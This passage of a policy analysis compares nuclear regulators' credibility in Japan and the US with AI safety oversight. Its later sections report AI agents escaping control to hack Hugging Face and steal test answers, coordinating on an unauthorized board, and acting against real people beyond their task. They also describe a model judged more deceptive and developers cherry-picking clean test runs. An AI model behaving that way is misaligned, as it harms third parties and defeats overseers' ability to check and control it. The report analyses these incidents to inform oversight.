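The committee did not directly link the president, Kingo Hayashi, or the chairman, Satoru Katsuno, to the manipulation. But top managers had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the application team over the slow review, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). This finding complicates the case for tough regulation, because a company gains more from deceiving a strict regulator than a lenient one. A strict regulator therefore has more need to check the raw data.

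Hayashi and Katsuno resigned at the end of September. Chubu said it would withdraw its applications, though Hayashi said the company would apply again after reforming itself. In November Chubu disciplined seven former executives, as Jiji Press reported in *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). It asked Katsuno, president when the misconduct occurred, to return half of six months' pay. The former head of nuclear civil engineering had to return half of two years' salary.

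On December 1, Japanese media reported that the NRA's staff had put the case in the most serious of four categories, and Xinhua reported that officials expected to penalize Chubu before the end of the year. The reactors never ran based on the false figures, so the fraud did not directly endanger anyone. But the NRA would probably not have found it without the whistleblower, and people near other plants have reason to ask whether the operators of those plants also submitted false data.

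### What the surveys found

The Japan Atomic Energy Relations Organization (JAERO), which exists to explain the benefits of nuclear energy, surveys the public every year. The figures for 2015 come from Katsuta and Suzuki, and the later ones from the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum.

| What Japan should do with nuclear power | 2015 | 2019 | Mid-2020s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase it or keep it at the level before the accident | 11.8% | 11.3% | 18.3% |
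| Phase it out gradually | 47.9% | 49.4% | 39.8% |
| Both groups together | 59.7% | 60.7% | 58.1% |

The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum concludes that most people have a positive attitude toward using nuclear power, but it includes those who want a gradual phase-out. Katsuta and Suzuki counted that group as critics and found a majority against nuclear power in 2015. On the industry's measure, support has barely changed in about ten years, though enthusiasm has grown. The share answering "I don't know" also rose, from 22.7 percent in 2019 to a record 33.1 percent. A third of these people said they were not sure what information they could trust.

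The 2019 survey came closest to measuring how much the NRA's approval matters to the public. Only 17.6 percent said they would accept restarts if reactors met the new standards, while 14.5 percent would not accept them even then. Half thought restarts lacked the public's understanding.

The public broadcaster NHK found even less support in a survey for the tenth anniversary of the accident. *People's Attitudes Found in a Public Opinion Survey* (Kobayashi, Nakayama and Kono, 2021) reports that 16 percent agreed with restarts, 39 percent disagreed and 44 percent neither agreed nor disagreed. In JAERO's most recent survey, most respondents were positive about restarts, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum. The two surveys asked different questions, so much of the gap may come from the wording. But ABC News also reports that acceptance of nuclear power has gradually grown as households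 face rising fuel costs. People can become more accepting of nuclear power because of fuel costs without trusting the NRA more.

Nobody appears to have asked the Japanese public the same question about the NRA year after year. In September 2014, Nakagawa surveyed 1,500 people, split equally among Fukushima, Aomori (which has a plant for reprocessing used fuel) and Tokyo. In that survey, 84.6 percent disagreed to some degree that they could leave decisions about nuclear safety to any specific administrative body, and nearly 90 percent gave negative answers to a question about transparency. That month, Tanaka said the NRA's efforts had had some success in restoring trust.

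The result reflects badly on the NRA, but slightly less than it seems to, because a person could respect the agency and still want courts and governors to have a say. Two of the three regions surveyed also had unusual reasons to care about nuclear safety, and the NRA was only two years old at the time. The survey cannot show what people thought after the NRA refused to let Tsuruga 2 restart or missed the fraud at Hamaoka.

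### Why openness may not have restored trust

Katsuta and Suzuki thought trust had not recovered because the public could not see efforts to improve safety. The NRA was already streaming its reviews, but few people have time to watch engineers discuss seismic waves for hours. In JAERO's recent survey, 27 percent of the undecided said there was too much information about nuclear power and 26 percent said there was too little, so publishing more documents would not satisfy them all.

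Openness also addresses only part of what people want from a regulator. Nakagawa points to earlier research in which trust depended on competence, honest motives and shared values. A broadcast meeting can show that officials are not doing favors in secret, but it is much less useful for judging their competence unless the viewer understands the engineering. It may also reveal that the officials' values differ from the viewer's. Someone who thinks no reactor should run in an earthquake zone is unlikely to change their mind after watching the NRA approve one.

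Nakagawa also stresses fair procedures, including a chance to discuss a decision and express an opinion. The NRA consults the public on new standards and explains important decisions to residents, but residents have no vote. Governors and mayors have the real influence, because power companies customarily seek local consent before a restart. That consent is an unreliable sign of trust, since many host towns depend on nuclear subsidies. Satsuma-Sendai, which hosts the Sendai plant, had received about $300 million in subsidies by 2017.

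Many residents also worry most about evacuation, which the NRA leaves to local governments and the cabinet. Residents therefore can't learn from recordings of NRA reviews whether they could get away in time. When Nakagawa surveyed 1,400 people around four plants in February 2015, only about a quarter knew about their area's evacuation plan.

People may also have been right to withhold some of their trust. The NRA broadcast its formal meetings, but the 2022 talks with METI's energy agency took place outside them. It also reviewed the Hamaoka data openly, but viewers would not have learned from the broadcasts that the operator had rigged it.

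## The American regulator and its independence since Fukushima

Within weeks of the Fukushima accident, the NRC asked a task force of senior staff, led by Charles Miller, what the accident meant for American plants. The task force reported in July 2011 that a similar accident was unlikely in the United States and that the plants posed no imminent risk. It still made twelve recommendations, including better protection against floods, earthquakes and a long loss of power.

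In March 2012 the NRC issued three orders. Operators had to keep portable pumps and generators that could cool the fuel if a plant lost all power, and install better water gauges in their used-fuel pools. Operators of reactors with containments like those at Fukushima Daiichi also had to install more reliable vents, although the commissioners later decided not to require filters on those vents. Separately, the NRC told every operator to recalculate the worst flood and earthquake its site could face.

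The NRC then proposed a permanent rule requiring operators to protect the emergency equipment against the recalculated hazards. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement. The equipment now has to withstand only the hazards that a plant's existing design accounts for, and the NRC decides plant by plant whether to demand more. Two of the three who voted for the change, Annie Caputo and David Wright, were still commissioners in 2025. Stephen Burns, a former NRC chairman, was one of the two dissenters.

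The majority had a reasonable argument, since operators had already bought the equipment and the NRC could still order improvements wherever the new figures justified them. But Japan's old regulator, NISA, had also known that Fukushima Daiichi needed reinforcement and treated the work as voluntary. The NRC was much more open about its decision. It published the staff's draft and each commissioner's written vote, so anyone could see what the staff wanted and why the majority overruled them.

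### What the public can no longer see

In February 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which requires independent agencies to submit significant rules to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs. Within days, Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC from 2012 to 2014, attacked the order in *Trump just assaulted the independence of the nuclear regulator* (2025).

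Judi Greenwald (2026), who runs the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that favors new reactors, lists what the NRC no longer publishes:

- draft proposed rules that go to the commissioners for a vote
- the commissioners' votes on those drafts
- draft final rules that go to the commissioners for a vote
- the commissioners' votes on those.

The public can still read and comment on a proposed rule, but only after the NRC and OIRA have agreed on it. According to *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026), this applies even to routine measures such as the yearly rule on license fees.

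If the same system had been in place in 2019, people could have compared the published proposal with the final rule and noticed that a requirement had disappeared, but they could not have read Burns's dissent or learned that the NRC's staff wanted to keep the requirement. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026), a summary of a private discussion at Columbia University, reports that one former official expects the NRC to withhold commissioners' votes for 20 or 25 years.

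It is also unclear who makes the final decision if the White House and the commissioners disagree. The NRC told Camacho that the president does. A participant at Columbia thought that a majority of the commissioners would still have to approve any safety rule, because the law gives each of them one vote and the chairman cannot overrule them. Either way, the public would probably not learn of the dispute.

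### Executive Order 14300 and the dismissal of Hanson

On May 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which deals only with the NRC. He wanted to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050. The order gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and 18 months to rewrite its regulations. According to *Maintaining the Credibility and Independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026), the order also suggests shrinking the agency while giving it this extra work.

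On June 13, 2025, the White House fired by email Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat whose term ran until 2029. Hanson called his dismissal illegal. The law lets a president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Burns and Ostendorff (2025) wrote in a letter to Congress, *The Importance of Maintaining Nuclear Safety*, that nobody had made such a finding. Senators had feared in 1979 that the White House could pressure a single administrator, but keeping five commissioners did not prevent such pressure.

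The NRC also fired its top career manager, and its general counsel resigned. The new general counsel came from the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, a role Congress separated from regulation in the 1970s. He and one of that department's legal advisers sit on a steering committee that recommends changes to the NRC. More than 400 people left the NRC in 2025 and 63 joined, a net loss of about 12 percent of its staff.

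David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, told senators that an Energy Department official had wanted the NRC to more or less "rubber-stamp" reactors approved by the Energy and Defense Departments. Wright said he had refused. Another person familiar with the meeting told Camacho that the official had proposed only that the agencies review designs at the same time. Caputo resigned that summer, citing family reasons, but two people told Camacho she had hinted that she was leaving in protest or to avoid being fired by Trump. Wright and Caputo had both voted to weaken the Fukushima rule, so resistance to outside control did not come only from people who wanted stricter regulation.

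### Where the new rules stand

The NRC has now proposed most of the rewrite. Ho Nieh, its chairman since January 2026, told Murphy that the work would continue well into 2027, past Trump's deadline (*US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026). This table's October and November entries come from agency announcements in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), a later notice on hearings, and *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

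| Subject | Change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Designs authorized by the Energy or War (formerly Defense) Department | Companies can use data from those departments' demonstration reactors | Final version announced October 22 |
| Contested licensing hearings | Most should end in about a year, the simplest in about six months | Final version announced October 30 |
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Reviews concentrate on new technology and important safety issues | Announced November 12 as a direct final rule; comments close December 17 |
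| Radiation protection | Operators no longer have to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable | Proposed; no final version appears to have come out |
| Reactor licensing | A 553-page overhaul | Proposed by early July |
| Licensing and oversight of new and existing plants | Fewer requirements that the NRC considers outdated | Proposed September 11 |

Under the first of these, a company still has to meet all the NRC's requirements and explain how its commercial plant differs from the demonstration reactor, for instance in its site or design. But some of the evidence will come from the Energy Department's process, which is less open. The NRC posts an applicant's reports and its staff's comments on them on its website, but a participant at Columbia said the Energy Department's website has nothing equivalent.

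The advisory committee consists of outside experts who meet in public and publish their advice. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, an article for investors, says the new rule ends mandatory committee reviews for 85 license renewals. The committee's current chairman supports the rule. If the committee skips a renewal, the public loses an independent opinion on an old plant. Many renewals may raise nothing new, but that is hard to judge in advance, since the NRC once treated small leaks as a minor issue.

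The NRC has also proposed a drastic cut in the hours it spends inspecting maintenance, security and radiation protection at existing plants, ABC 17 News reported. With fewer inspections to check operators' figures, a green grade on the NRC's website would be weaker evidence that a plant is running well.

### The radiation proposal

For about 50 years, American operators have had to keep radiation doses under fixed limits and, below those limits, "as low as reasonably achievable." A plant that could halve a worker's dose with a cheap shield, for example, was supposed to install it even if the worker was already under the limit. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the NRC wants to replace this general duty with specific requirements for different dose levels, with stricter measures near the limit. The limits would stay the same. Nieh said the change removes ambiguity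 and does not lower safety standards.

The limits alone allow a good deal of risk. A worker who received the full 5,000 millirem every year for 40 years would accumulate 200,000 millirem, which by a common estimate adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of dying of cancer. That estimate is based on the assumption that risk is proportional to dose, which Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider. Real doses are usually far lower, and the NRC is counting on its other standards and on industry practice to keep them down. The effect of the proposal therefore depends less on the limits than on whether operators keep reducing doses once they no longer have a general duty to.

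The Energy Department dropped the same principle in January 2026. According to a memo signed by the energy secretary, the change was partly meant to "advance those discussions" with the NRC about relaxing its standards. The memo is documentary evidence that a promoter tried to influence the regulator. Carpenter and Moss look for this kind of evidence in cases of capture, although here the pressure came from a government department and not directly from a company.

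### The argument over independence

Burns and former commissioner Ostendorff warned Congress in a letter that a single serious accident could ruin the planned expansion, just as Three Mile Island had set the industry back by reducing public support. They wanted a more efficient NRC but feared that speed would come before safety. Twenty-seven former senior officials backed the letter, including Charles Miller and Gary Holahan, who had both served on the 2011 task force.

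The former commissioners and senior staff at the Columbia discussion thought people trusted the NRC because it had expert staff, resisted political and industry pressure, and let the public take part in licensing. They thought nuclear power could lose its public support if reform damaged all three. One participant saw no immediate safety problem but worried that today's decisions could cause one later, after the people responsible had left office. Others feared that commissioners would now hesitate to oppose the White House, and that staff would doubt whether their managers would support an unpopular finding.

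These publications represent fewer independent opinions than their number suggests. Burns co-wrote three of them: the letter to Congress, *Why the US must protect the independence of its nuclear regulator* (2025) with two other former chairs, and *Trump is Gutting the NRC. Nuclear Deployment Will Face the Consequences* (2025) with colleagues at the think tank Third Way. Most of these critics also spent years at the NRC and have its reputation to defend. That is less true of Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who has often accused the NRC of favoring the industry. He still called keeping the NRC in its current form the best hope of preventing an American Fukushima.

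Nieh rejects the charge. "Independence does not mean isolation," he said at a conference in June, adding that the NRC should not ignore the country's needs (Acharya, 2026). In September he told Murphy that the NRC follows the administration's general policies but makes its own regulatory decisions and takes responsibility for them. He also said the NRC would spend more than 18 months on a reactor if safety required it.

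Nieh's distinction between general policy and particular decisions is sensible. Whether a particular pump will work in a flood is a technical question, but an elected government can reasonably decide that it wants more reactors and faster reviews. Congress had already asked for much of this in laws passed in 2019 and 2024. In the 2024 law, according to Geiger, it told the NRC to help civilian nuclear technology expand while protecting health and safety.

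But rules, such as those on radiation, involve both policy and technical judgments about harm. Three current officials told Camacho anonymously that the NRC makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department, and sometimes at their direction. Two Energy Department officials said that the administration's representative at the NRC had not told commissioners how to vote on specific matters. Nieh says he knows the agency is independent because he works there. People outside the agency could once check part of that claim by reading the drafts and votes.

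Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that supports nuclear power, argues in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that the NRC was never wholly independent. Presidents choose the commissioners, and Congress questions them, passes laws about their work and once made them revoke a policy on very small risks. Presidents have appointed people to make rules stricter as well as looser. Stein thinks these checks are deliberate, and that independence from the industry matters more than separation from the rest of government.

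Stein also faults the commissioners for being slow. Since 2019 they had taken an average of 270 days to vote on proposals from their staff, although their own procedures allow 18 to 60 days. Only a fifth of the votes were on time, and a commissioner could sometimes block a decision by not voting. A reactor that starts a year late may leave a gas or coal plant running for another year. Stein does not calculate the effect of these delays, and taking longer to vote does not necessarily mean the commissioners were being more cautious.

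Lyman doubts that regulation is the main obstacle to new reactors, and blames cheap natural gas and a lack of financing. White House review can also cause delays. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion energy in May 2025, but it went to OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, in July and was still there in February 2026.

Stein's history shows that political influence over the NRC is normal, but some kinds are more harmful than others. Appointing a commissioner with known views is public and requires the Senate's consent, whereas it is much harder to hold anyone responsible for changing a draft rule before anyone outside the government has seen it. Stein expects people to lose trust quickly if they think politics has replaced independent decisions, and he wants the advisory committee and the NRC's openness protected. He and the former commissioners therefore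 agree on much of what would damage trust and disagree mainly about how much the NRC has lost.

### What the polls show

Support for nuclear power in Gallup's polls fell from a record 62 percent in 2010 to 44 percent in 2016, when gasoline was cheap and fewer Americans worried about energy. It rose to 55 percent in 2023, according to ANS's *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support* (2025), and to 61 percent in March 2025. That last poll came weeks after the order on White House review, so it is of little use for measuring the order's effect.

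These later figures cover more of the dispute.

| View held by Americans | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Favor nuclear energy (Bisconti) | 72% (2025) | 77% |
| Put more emphasis on nuclear power (Gallup) | 39% (2021) | 46% |
| Favor a nuclear plant in their area (Gallup) | 40% (2007) | 45% |

Bisconti Research does not name a sponsor for its 2026 survey, though the Nuclear Energy Institute paid for its 2016 survey. The 2026 report includes advice on strengthening nuclear energy's "brand," so it is partly a marketing document. But its question on support is standard, and Gallup also found growing enthusiasm.

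The five-point rise in Bisconti's figure is probably more than chance. With about 1,000 people in each survey, random sampling alone would rarely produce a difference of more than four points, though the 2026 survey drew its respondents from an online panel. The starting year also matters. *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2025) noted that support had slipped slightly since 2024, so a comparison ending in 2025 could have suggested that the prediction was already coming true.

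Rising support is good evidence against the version of the prediction in which political control of the NRC quickly turns the country against nuclear power. It is much weaker evidence that people still trust the NRC, because worry about energy supplies is also a plausible cause of such a rise. Suppose 8 percent of Americans began supporting nuclear power because of that worry, while 3 percent stopped because they distrusted the regulator. Support would still rise from 72 to 77 percent, and the poll would not reveal the loss.

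Few people may have heard about the dispute, and people are unlikely to lose trust over a White House review they don't know about. Only 14 percent of respondents in Bisconti's 2026 survey felt very well informed about nuclear energy, and most Americans do not know how closely the NRC watches plants.

Bisconti's question on sources of accurate information is still the best available question about the NRC itself. In 2026, the NRC ranked behind safety experts at a nearby plant. A message about the NRC's monitoring was one of the best-rated safety messages. Elected officials were among the lowest-rated sources, even those whose politics the respondent generally agreed with, so the NRC's rating could suffer if people came to see it as speaking for politicians. But Bisconti did not ask whether people think the NRC is independent.

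Japan's experience makes the support figures less reassuring. Support for nuclear power there held up before Fukushima despite widespread doubt about its regulation, and collapsed only after the accident. The former commissioners warned mainly about what would happen after an accident, which no American poll in 2026 could test.

A pollster could test part of it now by telling a random half of respondents that the White House reviews the NRC's draft rules, then asking everyone whether they would believe the NRC if it said a nearby reactor was safe. The difference between the two halves' answers would show how much trust the NRC could lose as more people learn about the review.

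## What carries over to evidence about AI safety

Researchers who study how to govern artificial intelligence (AI) often look to nuclear technology for precedents. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do this and sorted them into four areas: the early years of a powerful technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Much of the work in the first three areas concerns weapons, including questions such as why the postwar American plan for international control of atomic energy failed, or whether AI needs a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Power plants matter mainly in the fourth area, which Hatz calls relatively new.

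The works on domestic regulation tend to recommend a strong outside regulator with its own experts, a requirement that developers show risks are below a set limit, and reporting of accidents and near misses. Hatz finds these works quite optimistic. They are written for regulators and companies, and none of the four areas covers whether the public believes what a regulator says.

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explicitly compare AI to nuclear reactors, not bombs. They liken an AI system escaping its developer's control to a meltdown, since both would be accidents with a useful technology. They cite research that found a "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan before 2011, and they worry about the same habit at AI companies, which may use their most advanced systems internally for a long time before any regulator sees them.

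### Methods borrowed from nuclear engineering

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular use of a system poses an acceptable level of risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a regulator or board of directors uses it to make a decision. The system counts as unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. By contrast, the NRC's inspector general thought that at Davis-Besse the agency had begun to demand proof of danger before it would close a plant.

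The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues sketched such a case in 2024. By July 2026 this argument was much harder to make about hacking, because models that OpenAI was testing had broken into another company's systems. A developer can instead argue that its safeguards work or that the model will not misuse its abilities, but Buhl and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to show this reliably for more dangerous systems. They also acknowledged critics who say that safety cases give false assurance. There is little hard evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

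A risk threshold is the level above which a risk is considered too high. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The AI safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched uses a limit of 1 in 10 million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people, a tenth of the Rasmussen report's estimate for 100 American reactors. Experience alone could never show that a model meets this limit, because 95 percent confidence would require about 30 million years without such a disaster.

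Nuclear engineers can at least base their risk estimates on the failure rates of pumps and valves. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base decisions on, and they warn that a numerical risk limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. For now, they want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, under which companies add extra safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things.

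*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) borrows the NRC's idea of defense in depth, under which "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon." The paper illustrates the idea with a bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and dropped two nuclear bombs. The accident disabled three of the four safety mechanisms on one of the bombs. The example supports having several layers, but it also shows that one event can disable most of them at once.

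These methods could improve the evidence about AI. But someone who cannot check a reactor's safety analysis cannot check an AI developer's safety case either, so they will still have to judge the people who wrote and reviewed it.

### Are the testers separate from the promoters?

The American testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that it gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. CAISSI has no permanent leader. It has stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August 2026.

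Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House promotes AI. Its website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, describes the country as in a race for the technology and adds, "We intend to win it." Japan had a similar arrangement when NISA was part of METI. Some people think being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more money and attention, and with $10 million a year it could use both. But more money would do little for public trust if CAISSI had less freedom to publish.

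Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is also part of a government department, the one for science and technology (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). It publishes far more than CAISSI, including findings awkward for developers. But it is not a regulator. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for the companies.

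AISI also depends on developers for access to their models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September 2026 that the two companies would not let AISI test new models. AISI has since tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, so the refusal was not permanent. Still, a developer that turns AISI away risks some bad publicity, while a nuclear operator would risk its licence by refusing NRC inspectors. AISI therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, although its critical findings suggest it has not held back much.

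The American government has a framework for testing AI models before release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary system that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days early. The White House finalized the framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act.

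On October 30 the government replied that all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, were exempt. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index, which lists a seven-page document containing the framework. The government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

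The government cited exemptions that cover classified information, material that other laws protect, and internal deliberations. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to pass them. But that is a weak reason to withhold the framework's legal basis or the names of its "trusted partners," which the nonprofit had also requested. The public cannot see the AI framework itself, whereas the NRC's critics complain that they can no longer see the drafts and votes behind a rule.

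The framework is voluntary, but the government has other ways to stop a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. In October the legal publication Lawfare described the resulting system as licensing in practice. Decisions made under this system may be sound, but outsiders cannot compare them with the framework's terms.

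The AI industry may also get to police itself. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the White House has signed an accord with six developers and that the director of national intelligence may let industry leaders set up a body for safety and security standards. The nuclear industry's self-policing body, INPO, kept its ratings secret, but it worked alongside a regulator that could close plants. President Trump has asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing," and ABC News reports that his administration has not said how it will monitor them.

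### Who chooses what the testers see?

Most evidence about a new AI model comes from its developer, just as most evidence about a reactor comes from its operator. At Hamaoka, the NRA's reviewers missed the fraud because they saw only the simulations the company had selected. An AI developer could similarly show reviewers only selected test results.

Suppose a model disobeys its instructions in 5 percent of runs, and its developer wants to publish a batch of 20 runs in which the model always obeys. The developer can keep running batches until it gets one.

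| Batches the developer runs | Chance that at least one is clean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36% |
| 3 | 74% |
| 5 | 89% |
| 10 | 99% |

Someone who sees only the clean batch cannot tell how many other batches there were. If the developer had to publish all 100 runs from five batches, the chance that none showed disobedience would be 0.6 percent.

A team that looks for faults in a test only when the result is bad will produce a similar bias without meaning to. As at Hamaoka, the remedy is for reviewers to see a complete record of the runs or repeat the tests themselves. Buhl and colleagues would include the test's code in the safety case, which would make repeating it easier.

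Once a company releases an AI model, outsiders can run their own tests on it, which they could not do with a commercial reactor. This advantage does not extend to models that a company uses only internally, or to the decision whether to release a model.

### Can anyone compel answers after an accident?

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped OpenAI's control during testing. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test, The Decoder reported. People first thought one or two agents had attacked. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), an outside investigation by METR, a research institute that studies AI risks, found that about 700 had attacked over six days. It also found that some 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000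 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. Early estimates of how much fuel had melted at Three Mile Island were also far too low.

METR published its findings within two months of the accident. According to its investigators' account in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, focusing on one week in July. OpenAI could redact their report, but they wrote that the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

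The investigation made the accident look much worse, so it was clearly not a whitewash. But OpenAI chose to let the investigators in, and they could not make anyone answer. The Kemeny Commission and NAIIC both had legal powers, and NAIIC got its evidence on the blackout rule only by using them. Investigators without such powers may not know what they have missed. OpenAI published its own report on the same day as METR's, and Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had still not disclosed everything.

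Governments have some power to compel evidence. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, and the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and fine them for refusing. But no government appears to have created a public commission on the Hugging Face attack like the ones that followed Three Mile Island and Fukushima.

METR wants developers to keep systematic records of such incidents and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth. Several laws already require some incident reports. This table describes the two American state laws as passed in 2025.

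| Law | When a developer must report | Who gets the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay after a serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Confidentiality rules protect the reports |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An anonymized yearly summary from 2027; public-records law does not cover the reports |
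| New York's RAISE Act | Within 72 hours | The state | Yearly reports from a new oversight office |

California defines an incident narrowly. Most categories require death, injury or enormous damage. Another covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. So it is unclear whether the law would cover agents that break into a company's servers without hurting anyone.

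The same arguments apply to keeping AI incident reports confidential as to INPO's reports. Secrecy may encourage people to report more frankly, but it also stops outsiders from spotting a warning that officials have missed, such as the one from Davis-Besse in 1977. A yearly summary without names would show the public roughly how many accidents happened, but not whether officials had ignored a warning.

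### Bad news and self-imposed limits

In August 2026, AISI reported an accident of its own, in which agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people in ways that went beyond their task. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. By October 1 it was ready to resume most of this work (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). In Eiser and White's experiments, people were fairly tolerant of managers who admitted serious mistakes. No survey appears to have tested whether people reacted to AISI's report in the same way, and probably few people outside the field heard about it.

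Bad news can be more expensive for a company. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

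In Slovic's study of nuclear managers, responding quickly to any sign of problems was the second most effective way to gain trust. Giving up a product launch is also harder to fake than a good test score. But OpenAI relied on its own tests and standards. People also learned, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, that the company had built a model it considered unfit for release. Someone who already distrusted OpenAI could easily take the decision as confirmation. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

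Anthropic went further and put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

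In Nakayachi and Watabe's experiments, companies that volunteered for monitoring recovered much more trust than companies that gave in to pressure. It is hard to say whether Anthropic volunteered or gave in. Twelve days before Amodei's announcement, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24. Amodei may have planned the delay long before, but outsiders cannot know that.

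The experiments also involved an outside committee that could close the factory if the company cheated, but nobody outside Anthropic can enforce its delay. The statement's organizers pointed out that in February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and objected that it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it. Their complaint is mainly about whether Anthropic's conduct matches its declared values, and Earle and Siegrist's research suggests that another good test result would do little to answer it.

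The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably distrust Anthropic for different reasons. The statement is good evidence that some well-informed people don't believe the company. Because the signers selected themselves, it doesn't show what the public thinks. It also doesn't show whether Anthropic would have been more trusted if it had warned less about its own technology.

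Kierans and colleagues suggest that voluntary promises may bind companies more than they seem to. American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, not merely by what was common. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat owner at fault for not having a working radio, although many other tugboats lacked one too. A court could treat a published AI safety standard similarly. Kierans and colleagues therefore argue that careful records would protect responsible developers from lawsuits.

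In Japan, by contrast, NISA and the power companies avoided findings that their opponents could use in court, and they left important decisions unrecorded. An AI developer's lawyers might advise it to do the same. Good records probably protect companies that act on their own warnings and harm those that don't, so companies that ignore warnings will be the least willing to keep good records.

### What the polls show

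Americans had little trust in AI companies or in the government's oversight of them even before the accidents of 2026. The Pew Research Center surveyed Americans in August 2024, under the previous administration, and published the results in April 2025. Sixty-two percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

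A second Pew report, in October 2025, found Americans more evenly split. About 44 percent trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 47 percent did not. Across 25 countries, a median of 55 percent trusted their own country to do so. The higher American figure doesn't show that trust had risen since the earlier survey, because the questions were different and a new president was in office.

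People still wanted regulation when trust was low. In a spring 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Similarly, in April 1979, two-thirds of Americans wanted nuclear plants to cut back until stricter rules were in force.

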